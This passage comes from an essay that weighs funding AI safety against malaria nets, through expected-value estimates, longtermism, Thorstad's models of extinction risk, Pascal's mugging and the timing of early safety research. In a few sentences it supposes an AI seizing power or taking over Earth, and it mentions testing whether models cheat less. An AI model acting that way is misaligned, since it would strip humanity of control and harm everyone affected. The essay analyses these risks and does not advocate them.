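This doesn't show that the next dollar would do more good if spent on nets than on AI safety. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, so nobody could spend $400 billion on preventing it at $4,100 a life. The best parts of such a large package would also do more good per dollar than its average. We can only guess how much of the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley prefer would come from the $10 billion for AI, but neither half nor a fiftieth is an absurd guess. At half, each $1 billion would cut the risk by 1 in 4,000, and the AI work would be more than eight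 times as good as nets. At a fiftieth, the nets would be nearly three times as good as the AI work.

### Are the numbers invented?

The journalist Dylan Matthews objected to calculations like these because the probabilities are "literally just made up". A $1,000 donation to an AI safety group might lower the risk of extinction by a decimal with 17 zeros, or by one with 66. He did not believe anyone could tell which.

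Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, a Slate Star Codex post, that we can tell, because almost nothing is as unlikely as the smaller number. To get near that probability, he imagined a researcher who wins the lottery for the second time in a row, just as a presidential election ends in a tie, and is then caught by a tornado, hit by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists, all within seconds. He argued that an invented number still has to be believable, and that choosing one forces people to check whether their intuition makes sense.

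He also argued that some conclusions hold even when the estimates behind them are far off. By one estimate, a doctor's work adds four years of healthy life to patients each year, while a tenth of the doctor's salary could add 300 if it went to an effective charity. Even if the first figure were fifty times too low, the donation would still add more.

Alexander's reply rules out the number with 66 zeros, but Matthews's worry still applies to the break-even calculation. To match the nets, a $1,000 donation has to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 34 billion. Believable estimates fall above and below that figure, and people have no useful intuition about whether a donation does three times better or three times worse than that. A modest error can therefore change the result of this comparison, though not of the one with doctors.

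The malaria figures also depend on judgement. GiveWell calls its estimates "extremely rough", advises against taking them literally, and has to decide how to weigh a death prevented against a rise in someone's income. Refusing to use uncertain numbers would rule out both options. It is better to publish the guess, try several others, and see which would change the decision.

### How much should weak evidence count?

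The evidence for malaria nets is far stronger than any evidence for AI safety work. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* uses a systematic review of trials to estimate that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%. GiveWell also compared Congolese households on either side of provincial borders where only one side had recently received nets, and found that malaria infections and child deaths were lower on that side. GiveWell then hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis.

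Nobody can run a similar study of extinction. Researchers can test whether a technique makes a model cheat less or makes its behaviour easier to monitor, but they then have to judge whether it would still work on a much more powerful system and whether companies would use it. Each judgement makes the estimate less reliable.

Cautious donors should therefore mark down an impressive estimate before comparing it with a well-tested one. Suppose the supporters of an AI safety programme calculate that $1 billion would cut the risk by 1 in 3,400, ten times the reduction needed to match the nets. A donor who thinks that only one in 20 such programmes achieves what its supporters expect, and the rest achieve nothing, should reduce the estimate to 1 in 68,000, which would make the nets twice as effective.

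Donors can discount an estimate without treating it as zero. If they funded only what they could test in trials, they would favour common dangers over rare ones regardless of the stakes, because a danger has to occur often before anyone can count the deaths prevented. The engineers who warned NASA about the seals on Challenger's booster rockets were right to recommend a delay, even though there had been no earlier shuttle disaster.

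### Duties to identifiable victims

When a miner is trapped underground, people will pay almost any price to rescue him, even if spending the same money on better ventilation would save more miners later. Many think this is justified because the trapped miner will die without help now, whereas each of his colleagues faces only a small risk. On this view, a sick child has a stronger claim to our help than billions of people who may never be in danger.

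One answer is that future victims will be just as real, and will have names and families by the time the danger arrives. People who refuse to pay for ventilation in a mine because nobody is trapped yet may later have to pay for a rescue.

The objection also supports malaria nets less than it seems to. The Congo grant should prevent about one death for every 690 additional nets, but nobody will ever know which children would have died without them, so these are statistical lives too. A duty to identifiable people is a better reason to treat a child who already has malaria than to hand out nets.

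A stronger version of the objection compares how much each person stands to gain. In the parts of Congo that the grant covers, about 0.88% of small children would die of malaria each year without nets, so effective protection lowers a child's yearly risk by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. At the break-even point, $1 billion spent on AI risk lowers everyone's risk by 0.003 percentage points, once. If we should help the people with most to gain before adding up small benefits to others, the nets come first even when both options save the same number of lives.

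Few people would accept the consequences of following that principle strictly. It would put an expensive operation for one patient ahead of a road-safety measure that saves hundreds of lives, because each driver gains so little from the measure. Governments add up small reductions in risk whenever they use the value of a statistical life. A more moderate view gives larger individual gains some extra weight, which raises the standard that AI work has to meet, but not to an impossible level.

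### Fairness to those worst off now

African children under five account for about 70% of malaria deaths, and many of them are among the poorest people alive. AI safety would protect rich and poor people alike, and someone may reasonably think that helping these children matters more than giving the same benefit to people who are already well off.

We can include this concern in the calculation by, for example, counting a life saved among the worst off three times as much. Then $1 billion spent on AI risk has to cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in 11,000 to match the same spending on nets. But extinction would kill the poorest people too, so their lives should get the same extra weight on both sides. If a tenth of humanity is that badly off, the required cut falls to about 1 in 13,500. The extra weight makes AI work harder to justify, but its effect is smaller than the uncertainty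 about whether the work succeeds.

The objection has more force against the government calculations. Shulman and Thornley count only American lives, and mention benefits to other countries as a further reason to act. A method based on what people would pay for safety also tends to give it a lower value where people have less money. The American government may have special duties to its own citizens, but a private donor who can give anywhere has less reason to use its figures.

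Fairness also bears on who should pay. It would be hard to justify taking money from malaria prevention to reduce a danger that some of the world's richest companies are creating. Jones raises the possibility of taxing the specialised chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research. If the companies that buy the chips bore the cost, the research would not need money from the malaria budget.

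## What changes if future generations count?

Counting future generations could make preventing extinction thousands of times more valuable or barely change its value, depending mainly on how long humanity would last if it avoided an AI catastrophe.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) estimates that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. If only the 8.2 billion people alive today count, that spending would save 82,000 lives in expectation, about a third of the 243,000 that malaria nets would save for the same money. But the paper's most cautious estimate is that 100 trillion people will live in the future. If they count too, the AI spending would save a billion lives in expectation, about 4,000 times as many as the nets.

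### The argument from the size of the future

Greaves and MacAskill defend a strong form of longtermism. They hold that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, meaning everything from about a century onwards. Their main argument has five premises:

1. Far more people are likely to live in the future than are alive now.
2. A person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives.
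3. The world is better if more people live good lives in it.
4. People today can change the chance that this large future happens.
5. We should choose the option with the highest expected value.

They conclude that the best things we can do now are the ones that do most for the far future.

The figure of 100 trillion lives assumes that humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, roughly a million years, or 10,000 centuries. At 10 billion lives a century, that makes 100 trillion (10¹⁴). The number is far larger if people settle other planets or if computers can host conscious minds. Greaves and MacAskill cite estimates of 10³⁶ lives for a civilisation spread across the Milky Way, and 10⁴⁵ if its members are digital.

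Someone who gives galactic settlement a 1 in 10,000 chance must still add 10³² lives to the expected total, so the largest future they take at all seriously dominates the sum. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and use the smaller figures to show how much depends on that estimate.

The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. Extinction is an exception because it is permanent, so a small change in its probability affects everything that might come afterwards. The table gives estimates of how many lives $100 would save in expectation. The estimate for malaria nets includes only benefits in the next century or so.

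| Use of $100 | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the most cautious estimate, only AI safety does more good than bed nets, and it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, far below the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. They also assume that spending $1 billion would remove at least 1% of that risk. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates.

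The argument can sound strange to an outsider. The journalist Dylan Matthews heard it in 2015 at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good (NextBillion, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*, 2015, a reprint of the opening of his report). When he expressed doubts about AI risk, people told him that even an infinitesimal rise in the odds of 10⁵² people existing "saves way more lives than poverty reduction ever could".

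The figure of 10⁵² comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), and assumes that humans will travel between solar systems and that human minds will run on computers. In a passage that Slate Star Codex reproduces from Matthews, Bostrom gives the figure a 1% chance of being right. He concludes that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives, or a hundred billion times a billion, but multiplying his figures gives 10³⁰. An error that large doesn't change the argument's conclusion, so Matthews's unease about it is understandable.

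### Do people who never exist lose anything?

Some economists discount future welfare simply because it is in the future. At 1% a year, a life five centuries from now counts for less than a hundredth of a life today. If the population stays steady, the whole future then counts for no more than a single century would without discounting. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument. They reply that nearly all moral philosophers reject such discounting, as did 38% of the economists in a survey of specialists.

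A fixed discount on future generations reduces their weight much less than one that compounds every year. Ryan Carey points out in *A response to Matthews on AI risk* that if each of the next dozen generations counted only a tenth as much as ours, together they would still outweigh us.

People disagree much more about whether extra good lives make the world better. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. At today's population, the second war would kill only 82 million more people than the first, but Parfit thought it would be many times worse because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

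His judgement fits the *total view*, which holds that every good life adds value, so the loss of a future person's life is the same whether extinction or something else prevents it. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but it would not make people who never exist worse off.

The person-affecting view matches how most of us think about having children. Few people believe that a couple who decide not to have a third child have deprived that child of anything. The total view implies that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members are all very happy.

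But the person-affecting view has trouble with climate change. Cutting emissions affects how people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so a century later a different set of people will be alive than if we had not cut them. Lower emissions would not have given the people in a hotter world better lives, because those people would never have existed. Most of us still think it would be wrong to leave them that world.

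Extinction would also end every culture and leave science and the arts unfinished, which is a further reason to prevent it, even for someone who doesn't see unborn people as victims. But this doesn't justify multiplying the loss by 100 trillion.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the argument about extinction depends on population ethics. They think AI is partly an exception, because an AI that seized power, or a dictator who used one, might rule a huge population for as long as civilisation lasted. Preventing this would improve lives that were going to exist anyway, which many person-affecting views can count as a benefit. Stricter ones cannot if different people would exist in the two futures. If AI instead killed everyone and left nothing conscious behind, the calculation on a person-affecting view would be roughly the same as the one for people alive today.

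Müller and Spielkamp objected that such calculations leave no room for rights. Greaves and MacAskill accept that some acts may be wrong however much good they would do, and deny that the long-term good could justify atrocities. Their argument is mainly about choices such as which charity to support or which career to enter, which don't require violating anyone's rights.

### How long would the future last?

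A long future is valuable only if humanity survives to have it. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works out what happens if the danger never goes away. Suppose every century is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. We receive this century's value only if we survive it, which has a probability of 1 − *r*. We receive the next century's value only if we survive both, which has a probability of (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

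*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it secures the value of this century, *v*, as well as the future that follows, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*, so the programme is worth:

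*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

If the risk is the same in every century, the value of halving it for this century doesn't depend on how high it is. For example, halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries on average. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by only one point, but survival is worth 50 centuries. Either way, the reduction is worth half a century. Even removing all of this century's risk adds just one century's value, because the same danger returns in the next.

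Thorstad's result implies that, contrary to the usual assumption, a greater danger of extinction does not strengthen the case for preventing it for people who think the danger is both high and permanent, because they should expect a short future.

More optimistic assumptions about the future strengthen the case for reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows linearly, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as this one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth half as much as this century itself. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 times as much as this century. If every century has the same value but the risk is cut by a tenth in all future centuries too, the gain is only five-ninths of a century's value.

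### Will the danger pass?

Reducing the risk has astronomical value again if the risk will soon fall sharply. Thorstad calls the assumption that it will the *time of perils* hypothesis, after an idea of the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 of a century, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety.

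Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. The next table combines this estimate with different scenarios for later risk, assuming 10 billion lives a century.

| Who counts, and what later risk is like | Lives saved by $1 billion | Compared with malaria nets |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 82,000 | A third as good |
| Everyone; 20% a century for ever | 500,000 | 2 times as good |
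| Everyone; 20% for ten centuries, then 0.1% | 14 million | 57 times |
| Everyone; 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 80 million | 330 times |
| Everyone; 0.1% a century for ever | 100 million | 410 times |
| 100 trillion future people | 1 billion | 4,100 times |

Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate is that humanity has 100 trillion lives ahead of it. If the risk never changed, it would have to be about 1 in 10,000 per century for that to be true. But they put the risk from AI alone at 1 in 1,000 or more this century, so even this estimate depends on at least a fair chance that the risk will fall.

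Thorstad considers several reasons why the risk might fall. Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, but nobody has explained how wisdom would reduce the risk so far or so fast. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that societies will spend more on safety as they get richer, much as they do on a clean environment. Thorstad replies that most of the danger comes from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids, for example, could also send one towards Earth. Settling other planets would protect humanity from a supervolcano, but probably not from a hostile AI that had already taken over Earth.

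Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period. If an AI capable of destroying humanity did what people wanted, it might also protect them from engineered diseases, wars and other AI systems. Surviving its arrival could then make every later century safer. But powerful AI might instead give many more people the means to cause a disaster, and developers might have to solve the control problem again for each new generation of systems.

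Longtermists don't have to be confident that the danger will pass. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 of a century if the danger is permanent, but 160 centuries if the danger falls to 0.01% after two centuries. Someone who gives the safer future only a 1% chance should still value the cut at about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as someone who rules it out.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies similarly to Thorstad by quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. A very low chance seems easier to defend than he suggests. Humanity would need an average risk of about 1 in 14 million a century to have an even chance of lasting that long, and Toby Ord estimates the risk from natural disasters alone at 1 in 10,000 for the next century.

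It is also hard to know which actions would help. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a medieval longtermist who tries to benefit the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently, and never thinks of promoting science. They accept that we may be making similar mistakes, but say it would be too pessimistic to assume that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

### Pascal's mugging

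Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a million lives tomorrow. You are almost certain he is lying. But if you decide by expected value alone, he can still get your wallet by promising to save a trillion lives, or as many more as it takes.

This puzzle is known as *Pascal's mugging*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, devised it, and Bostrom later wrote a version with the philosopher Blaise Pascal as the victim. In Matthews's version, a wizard wants $10 for a spell to prevent human extinction. Carey replied to Matthews that Yudkowsky had presented the mugging as an unsolved problem and never as a reason to fund AI safety.

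A person who hands over the wallet shows *fanaticism*, which means preferring any tiny chance of a large enough good to a moderate good that is certain. One argument against handing it over is the "leverage penalty", which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* attributes to the economist Robin Hanson. Very few people can ever decide the fate of trillions of others, so the more lives the stranger claims to control, the less we should believe him.

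The same penalty would count against the idea that people alive now can decide the fate of 10²⁴ others. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could make us dismiss such claims even when they are probable enough to take seriously. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, for instance, the number of lives at stake would be no reason to doubt their measurements.

### The cost of rejecting fanaticism

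Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that it is harder than it sounds to just ignore very small probabilities. A 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives seems better than saving 1,000 for certain. We can continue with a series of gambles, multiplying the probability by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten at each step. After about 2,750 steps, the chance of saving anyone is 1 in a trillion. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last must be better than saving 1,000 people for certain.

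Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for comparing such options has to do at least one of three unattractive things:

- **Recklessness:** accept the final gamble, and give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one.
- **Timidity:** reject one of the steps, so that at some point no increase in the number of lives, however large, makes up for a very slightly lower chance of saving them.
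- **Non-transitivity:** accept every step as an improvement, but deny that the final gamble must therefore be better than the option at the start.

Recklessness and timidity are familiar faults. In a *Summary* of the paper, Francis compares timidity to running out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and recklessness to borrowing £20,000 from a loan shark for a party to celebrate tomorrow's lottery win.

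*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that fanaticism is the least bad option. In a *Summary* of the paper, Harris imagines a donor with £1,500 who could buy malaria nets and very probably save a life. The donor could instead fund a project to simulate human brains on computers, which is probably physically impossible but would be enormously valuable if it worked. Most people would buy the nets, but Wilkinson thinks any theory that always supports that choice has worse implications in other cases.

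For example, a theory could avoid fanaticism by giving additional good lives less weight as the total amount of good in the world's history grows. The donor's choice might then depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, although neither charity can affect them. Another theory might ignore every chance below 1 in a billion. It would then treat two almost identical gambles completely differently if their chances were just on opposite sides of that cut-off.

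People can still refuse to pay the mugger, but if they dismiss longtermism as fanatical, they need to say which of the unwelcome consequences they accept. Greaves and MacAskill call fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their own argument might fail, and think that nobody can yet settle the question confidently.

### Which probabilities are tiny?

The chance of an AI catastrophe is far larger than the tiny probabilities at issue in Pascal's mugging. The 2023 survey's median of 5% is 50 billion times larger than the 1 in a trillion at the end of Beckstead and Thomas's chain. But the chance that one donor or researcher prevents the catastrophe is far smaller than the chance of the catastrophe itself.

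| Event | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 1 in 20 | Median in the 2023 survey |
| $1 billion prevents one | 1 in 100,000 | Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound |
| A researcher's 40-year career prevents one | 1 in 12.5 million | The same rate, at $200,000 a year |
| A $10,000 donation prevents one | 1 in 10 billion | The same rate |

Greaves and MacAskill point out that cycling 35 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet. A government or a large foundation can act on probabilities higher than that. Political campaigning is a better comparison for a researcher. Carey quotes Rob Wiblin's estimate that a volunteer has between a 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million chance of swinging an American presidential election. The researcher's chance is just below that range, and people rarely object to volunteering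 on the grounds that the chance is too small.

Everyday comparisons don't help with a chance as small as 1 in 10 billion, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case is less clear for individual donors. But 100,000 people giving $10,000 each would raise the whole $1 billion, and it would be odd if their joint project were sensible but every contribution to it were foolish. A donor who wants to be fairly sure of having helped somebody still has a reason to choose nets, since $10,000 spent on them saves two or three lives on average. But that reason concerns the donor's own role rather than how many people live or die.

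Counting very large possible futures also brings in tiny probabilities. If a donor thinks humanity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the galaxy, the chance that a $10,000 gift both prevents a catastrophe and leads to such a future is about 1 in 100 trillion. An argument that depends on outcomes this unlikely does resemble Pascal's mugging.

Longtermists can avoid most of this problem by leaving space travel and digital minds out of the calculation. If Greaves and MacAskill are right about what $1 billion achieves, AI spending matches the nets once about 24 billion lives are at stake, or about two and a half centuries of people at 10 billion a century. If the spending is a thousand times less effective than they think, matching the nets would require humanity to last about 2,400 centuries on average. If the extinction risk is constant, it would have to be below about 1 in 2,400 a century.

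## Does work done before the danger is clear achieve anything?

Some early work has been useful. All the leading AI laboratories now use a training method that safety researchers helped develop in 2017, and people who started early built a field that others could join. But some early work addressed kinds of AI that have not been built, and some may have brought dangerous AI closer.

### The exchange of 2008

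Aaronson gave several reasons in *The Singularity Is Far* for not spending his life on superintelligent AI. The one he considered most important came from theoretical computer science, where people often can state a problem exactly but have no idea how to solve it, so they learn to look for an easier question that someone will have to answer first anyway. He also thought that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way that it was the wrong one. Finally, he cited comparative advantage as a reason to leave the subject to the few people already studying it, as he left asteroids to others.

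His guess that human-level AI was centuries or millennia away supported all of this. He asked one reader how anyone could know how to prepare for something that distant, or whether preparing "might actually do more harm than good."

Vladimir Nesov replied that people needed a plan for shaping AI before they knew how to build it, because a first mistake might leave no chance to correct it. Aaronson said he understood the argument but wondered how much thinking would help at such an early stage. "We don't know that it's an early stage," Nesov answered. He said that someone might find the key to AI within a year, and that there was not yet a research community that understood the problem.

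Eliezer Yudkowsky had already told Aaronson that he was mistaking his own ignorance for knowledge that AI was far away. Yudkowsky wrote that flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years off. Aaronson doubted the atomic energy example, because physicists in the 1930s soon understood that a bomb was feasible if a whole country turned itself into a uranium factory. Another reader gave an example of the opposite mistake. In the 1960s, leading experts thought that making a computer see was about as hard as a student's summer project, and forty years later nobody had managed it.

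People evidently expect research breakthroughs too early in some cases and too late in others, which supports Nesov's point about the date. It does not show whether early thinking helps, which is what Aaronson asked.

The economist Robin Hanson tried to answer it in *Aaronson on Singularity*, arguing that study could greatly reduce our ignorance and that the purpose was to avoid being taken by surprise. But Hanson agreed that hand-coded AI was far off. He wanted policymakers to plan for the simulation of whole human brains on computers, which he thought likely within about half a century. The AI that arrived first learned from enormous amounts of text instead, so a detailed plan for simulated brains would have needed a lot of rewriting.

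### Aaronson's change of position

By 2022 Aaronson was spending a year at OpenAI, working on safety. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he recalled that the stupidest thesis he had ever heard had once seemed to him to be Kurzweil's belief that enough computing power would somehow produce intelligence. He now admitted that Kurzweil had been "way more right than most of us expected".

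He had known about the AI safety movement since about 2006 but kept his distance. Even if a superintelligent AI might one day kill everyone, he could not see what anyone wanted him to do about it. He thought a science needed either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to show researchers when they had gone wrong. AI safety seemed to have neither, and he feared that people in such a field would work on whatever its leaders considered important.

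Aaronson thought this had changed in the three years before the lecture. Systems such as the language model GPT-3 were too weak to threaten anyone, but researchers could use them to test safety measures. His own projects included a watermark for text written by language models, according to the UT Austin Machine Learning Laboratory's *2023 Machine Learning Laboratory Public Lecture with Scott Aaronson* (2023).

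Aaronson worked on the problem without becoming a pessimist. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

The episode shows that an excellent computer scientist could badly misjudge the pace of AI, and that Nesov was right to distrust anyone's sense of how early it was. But that doesn't mean Aaronson should have switched to AI safety in 2008. By his own account, useful experiments became possible only in about 2019, and he may have done more good in the meantime by studying quantum computing. The episode is also a single case, and anyone who collects only examples of technologies that arrived sooner than expected will conclude that starting early is always worthwhile.

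### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known argument against starting early. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be crowded and polluted in a few hundred years, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it now.

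Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in 2016, where he said he did not object to committees studying the danger but did not want to be on one (Fortune, 2016). A year later he added a version of the distraction argument, saying that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of lost jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to him in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). Russell argued that when to start depends on how long the preparation will take as well as when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also thought Mars was a poor comparison, because companies were spending heavily on more capable AI, while nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars. He thought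 a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity there without considering what people would breathe.

Russell's asteroid analogy answers the claim that a distant danger can wait, but not Ng's other claim, that he did not know how to work on it productively. Engineers who know an asteroid's size and orbit can start designing something to deflect it, but in 2015 nobody knew what a dangerous AI would look like, or even whether it would use the methods that existed then.

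As another example of misplaced confidence, Russell cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. Russell notes that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. This is a good reason not to rule out a breakthrough, but it doesn't help us decide what to do before one happens.

Ng's forecast has shortened from hundreds or perhaps thousands of years in 2015 to decades, according to the headline of *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board. Preparation time would hardly matter if AGI were a thousand years away, but it matters a great deal if Ng is right that AGI is decades away, even if the people who expect it within a few years are wrong.

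### When is early work worth most?

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) sets out the main considerations. The main argument for waiting is what he calls *nearsightedness*: the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that another kind mattered more, that regulation would have been more useful, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

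He gave four reasons why other work is worth more if people do it early:

- A movement heading in the wrong direction wastes less if it changes course sooner.
- People and organisations that improve their skills early have longer to use them.
- Recruits can bring in more recruits, so an hour spent on building a movement might produce a hundred hours of later work.
- Some tasks have to follow one another, like the floors of a skyscraper, and extra workers at the end cannot make up for a late start.

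Ord was least sure about the last of these, because in business such sequences seemed to take only a couple of years. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast could lose its values or collapse. He favoured building the field first and leaving most technical research until later. Surveys at the time suggested that human-level AI would arrive between about 2040 and 2050.

But nobody knew that date, and *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) showed that this uncertainty strengthens the case for some early research. When people have very little idea how hard a problem is, doubling the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it, whether the total rises from 10 years of work to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. An extra year of work is therefore worth less when more people will work on the problem. If AI comes soon, few people will have had time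 to contribute, so each person's work will add more to the chance of solving it.

In an example with invented figures, dangerous AI has a 20% chance of arriving in five years and an 80% chance of arriving in twenty. Researchers will have done 1,000 years of work by the early date and 10,000 by the late one, so we can score an extra year of research as 10 points if AI comes early and 1 point if it comes late. A donor can pay for a year of research now, save the money until the problem is clearer, or train new researchers.

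Research done now loses half its value if AI comes late, because some of it will turn out to address the wrong problem. Saving money and training researchers now achieves nothing if AI comes early. If AI comes late, the savings pay for one year of well-aimed research, and the new researchers do five years' worth.

| Use of the money | AI in five years | AI in twenty years | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
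| Research now | 10 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Save, then research | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Train researchers | 0 | 5 | 4.0 |

Research now scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 2.4. Most of that comes from the case where AI arrives early, although it will probably arrive late. Training scores higher, but the two would tie if training produced three extra years of research instead of five. Saving scores lowest, even if investment doubled the money.

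The ranking depends on the chance of an early arrival. If that chance were 1%, saving would score 0.99 and research now only about 0.6. Research now beats saving only if the chance is above roughly 1 in 21. Aaronson and Nesov could both have accepted this reasoning in 2008 and still disagreed about research, because Aaronson thought an early arrival very unlikely. If AI had been centuries away, training would have achieved little too, since the trainees would have died before it arrived.

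Cotton-Barratt collected real estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He compared safety work for AI that arrives within twenty years with work for AI that arrives in the fifty years after that. The median answers were that:

- the early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as the later one;
- work aimed at it was 1.5 times as relevant;
- the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total.

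Multiplying these together makes extra work on the early problem about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on the later one. In a second model, where work done now attracts more work later, work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable. The individual answers varied so much that combining the most extreme ones in the first model gives ratios from about 0.1 to about 150. Cotton-Barratt was reluctant to take the results at face value. He concluded that neither kind of work was likely to be hundreds of times better than the other, and that work on the later problem was useful mainly for attracting more work. He also thought the models gave weak support for putting more effort into the possibility that AI comes soon.

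Ord returned to the question in March 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His median date for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong is now 2038, but his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about 20%, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord wants governments and academics to do more in case AI comes early, and suspects that AI safety specialists neglect slower projects.

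Ord's example of early work that paid off is AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI. When Allan Dafoe mentioned the term to him about ten years earlier, Ord did not know what it meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field. This is good evidence that a few people can start a field quickly, but it does not show whether their work has made a catastrophe less likely.

### Asteroids and feedback

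Searching for asteroids is a much easier kind of early work. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* notes that the risk is spread roughly evenly over time, so there is no reason to wait for it to become clearer. Astronomers can also measure their progress by counting the objects they have found. But the search does not remove the danger. According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, none of the methods proposed for deflecting asteroids would work on one large enough to cause human extinction. Finding such an asteroid early would at least give people time to invent a better method.

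A speaker at a 2015 conference on effective altruism argued for work on global poverty by contrasting asteroids with AI. Governments understood asteroids and paid for the search for them, so extra donations would add little. AI risk had few researchers and little money, but the speaker could not see how anyone working on it would know if they were making progress. They might prove theorems about the properties of a safe AI and earn mathematicians' respect, yet never find out that they had chosen the wrong theorems.

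In 2022 the speaker reread the talk and judged this part mostly wrong. Knowing little about AI risk had been a reason to study it, because learning more could reveal projects more valuable than the best work on poverty. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and others published about a year after the talk, had helped move the field towards experiments. The speaker had also become less confident that governments deal well with familiar dangers, partly because of how they handled a pandemic.

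By 2022, the best projects on existential risk were short of people rather than money, so despite the reversal, the speaker did not tell donors to move their money there from poverty. But many people choosing a career could probably do more good by working on existential risk.

### What became of the early ideas?

The clearest success is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. This lets developers train a model to be helpful even though nobody can define helpfulness exactly. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls RLHF the foundational technique of current alignment work and says that all the leading laboratories use it.

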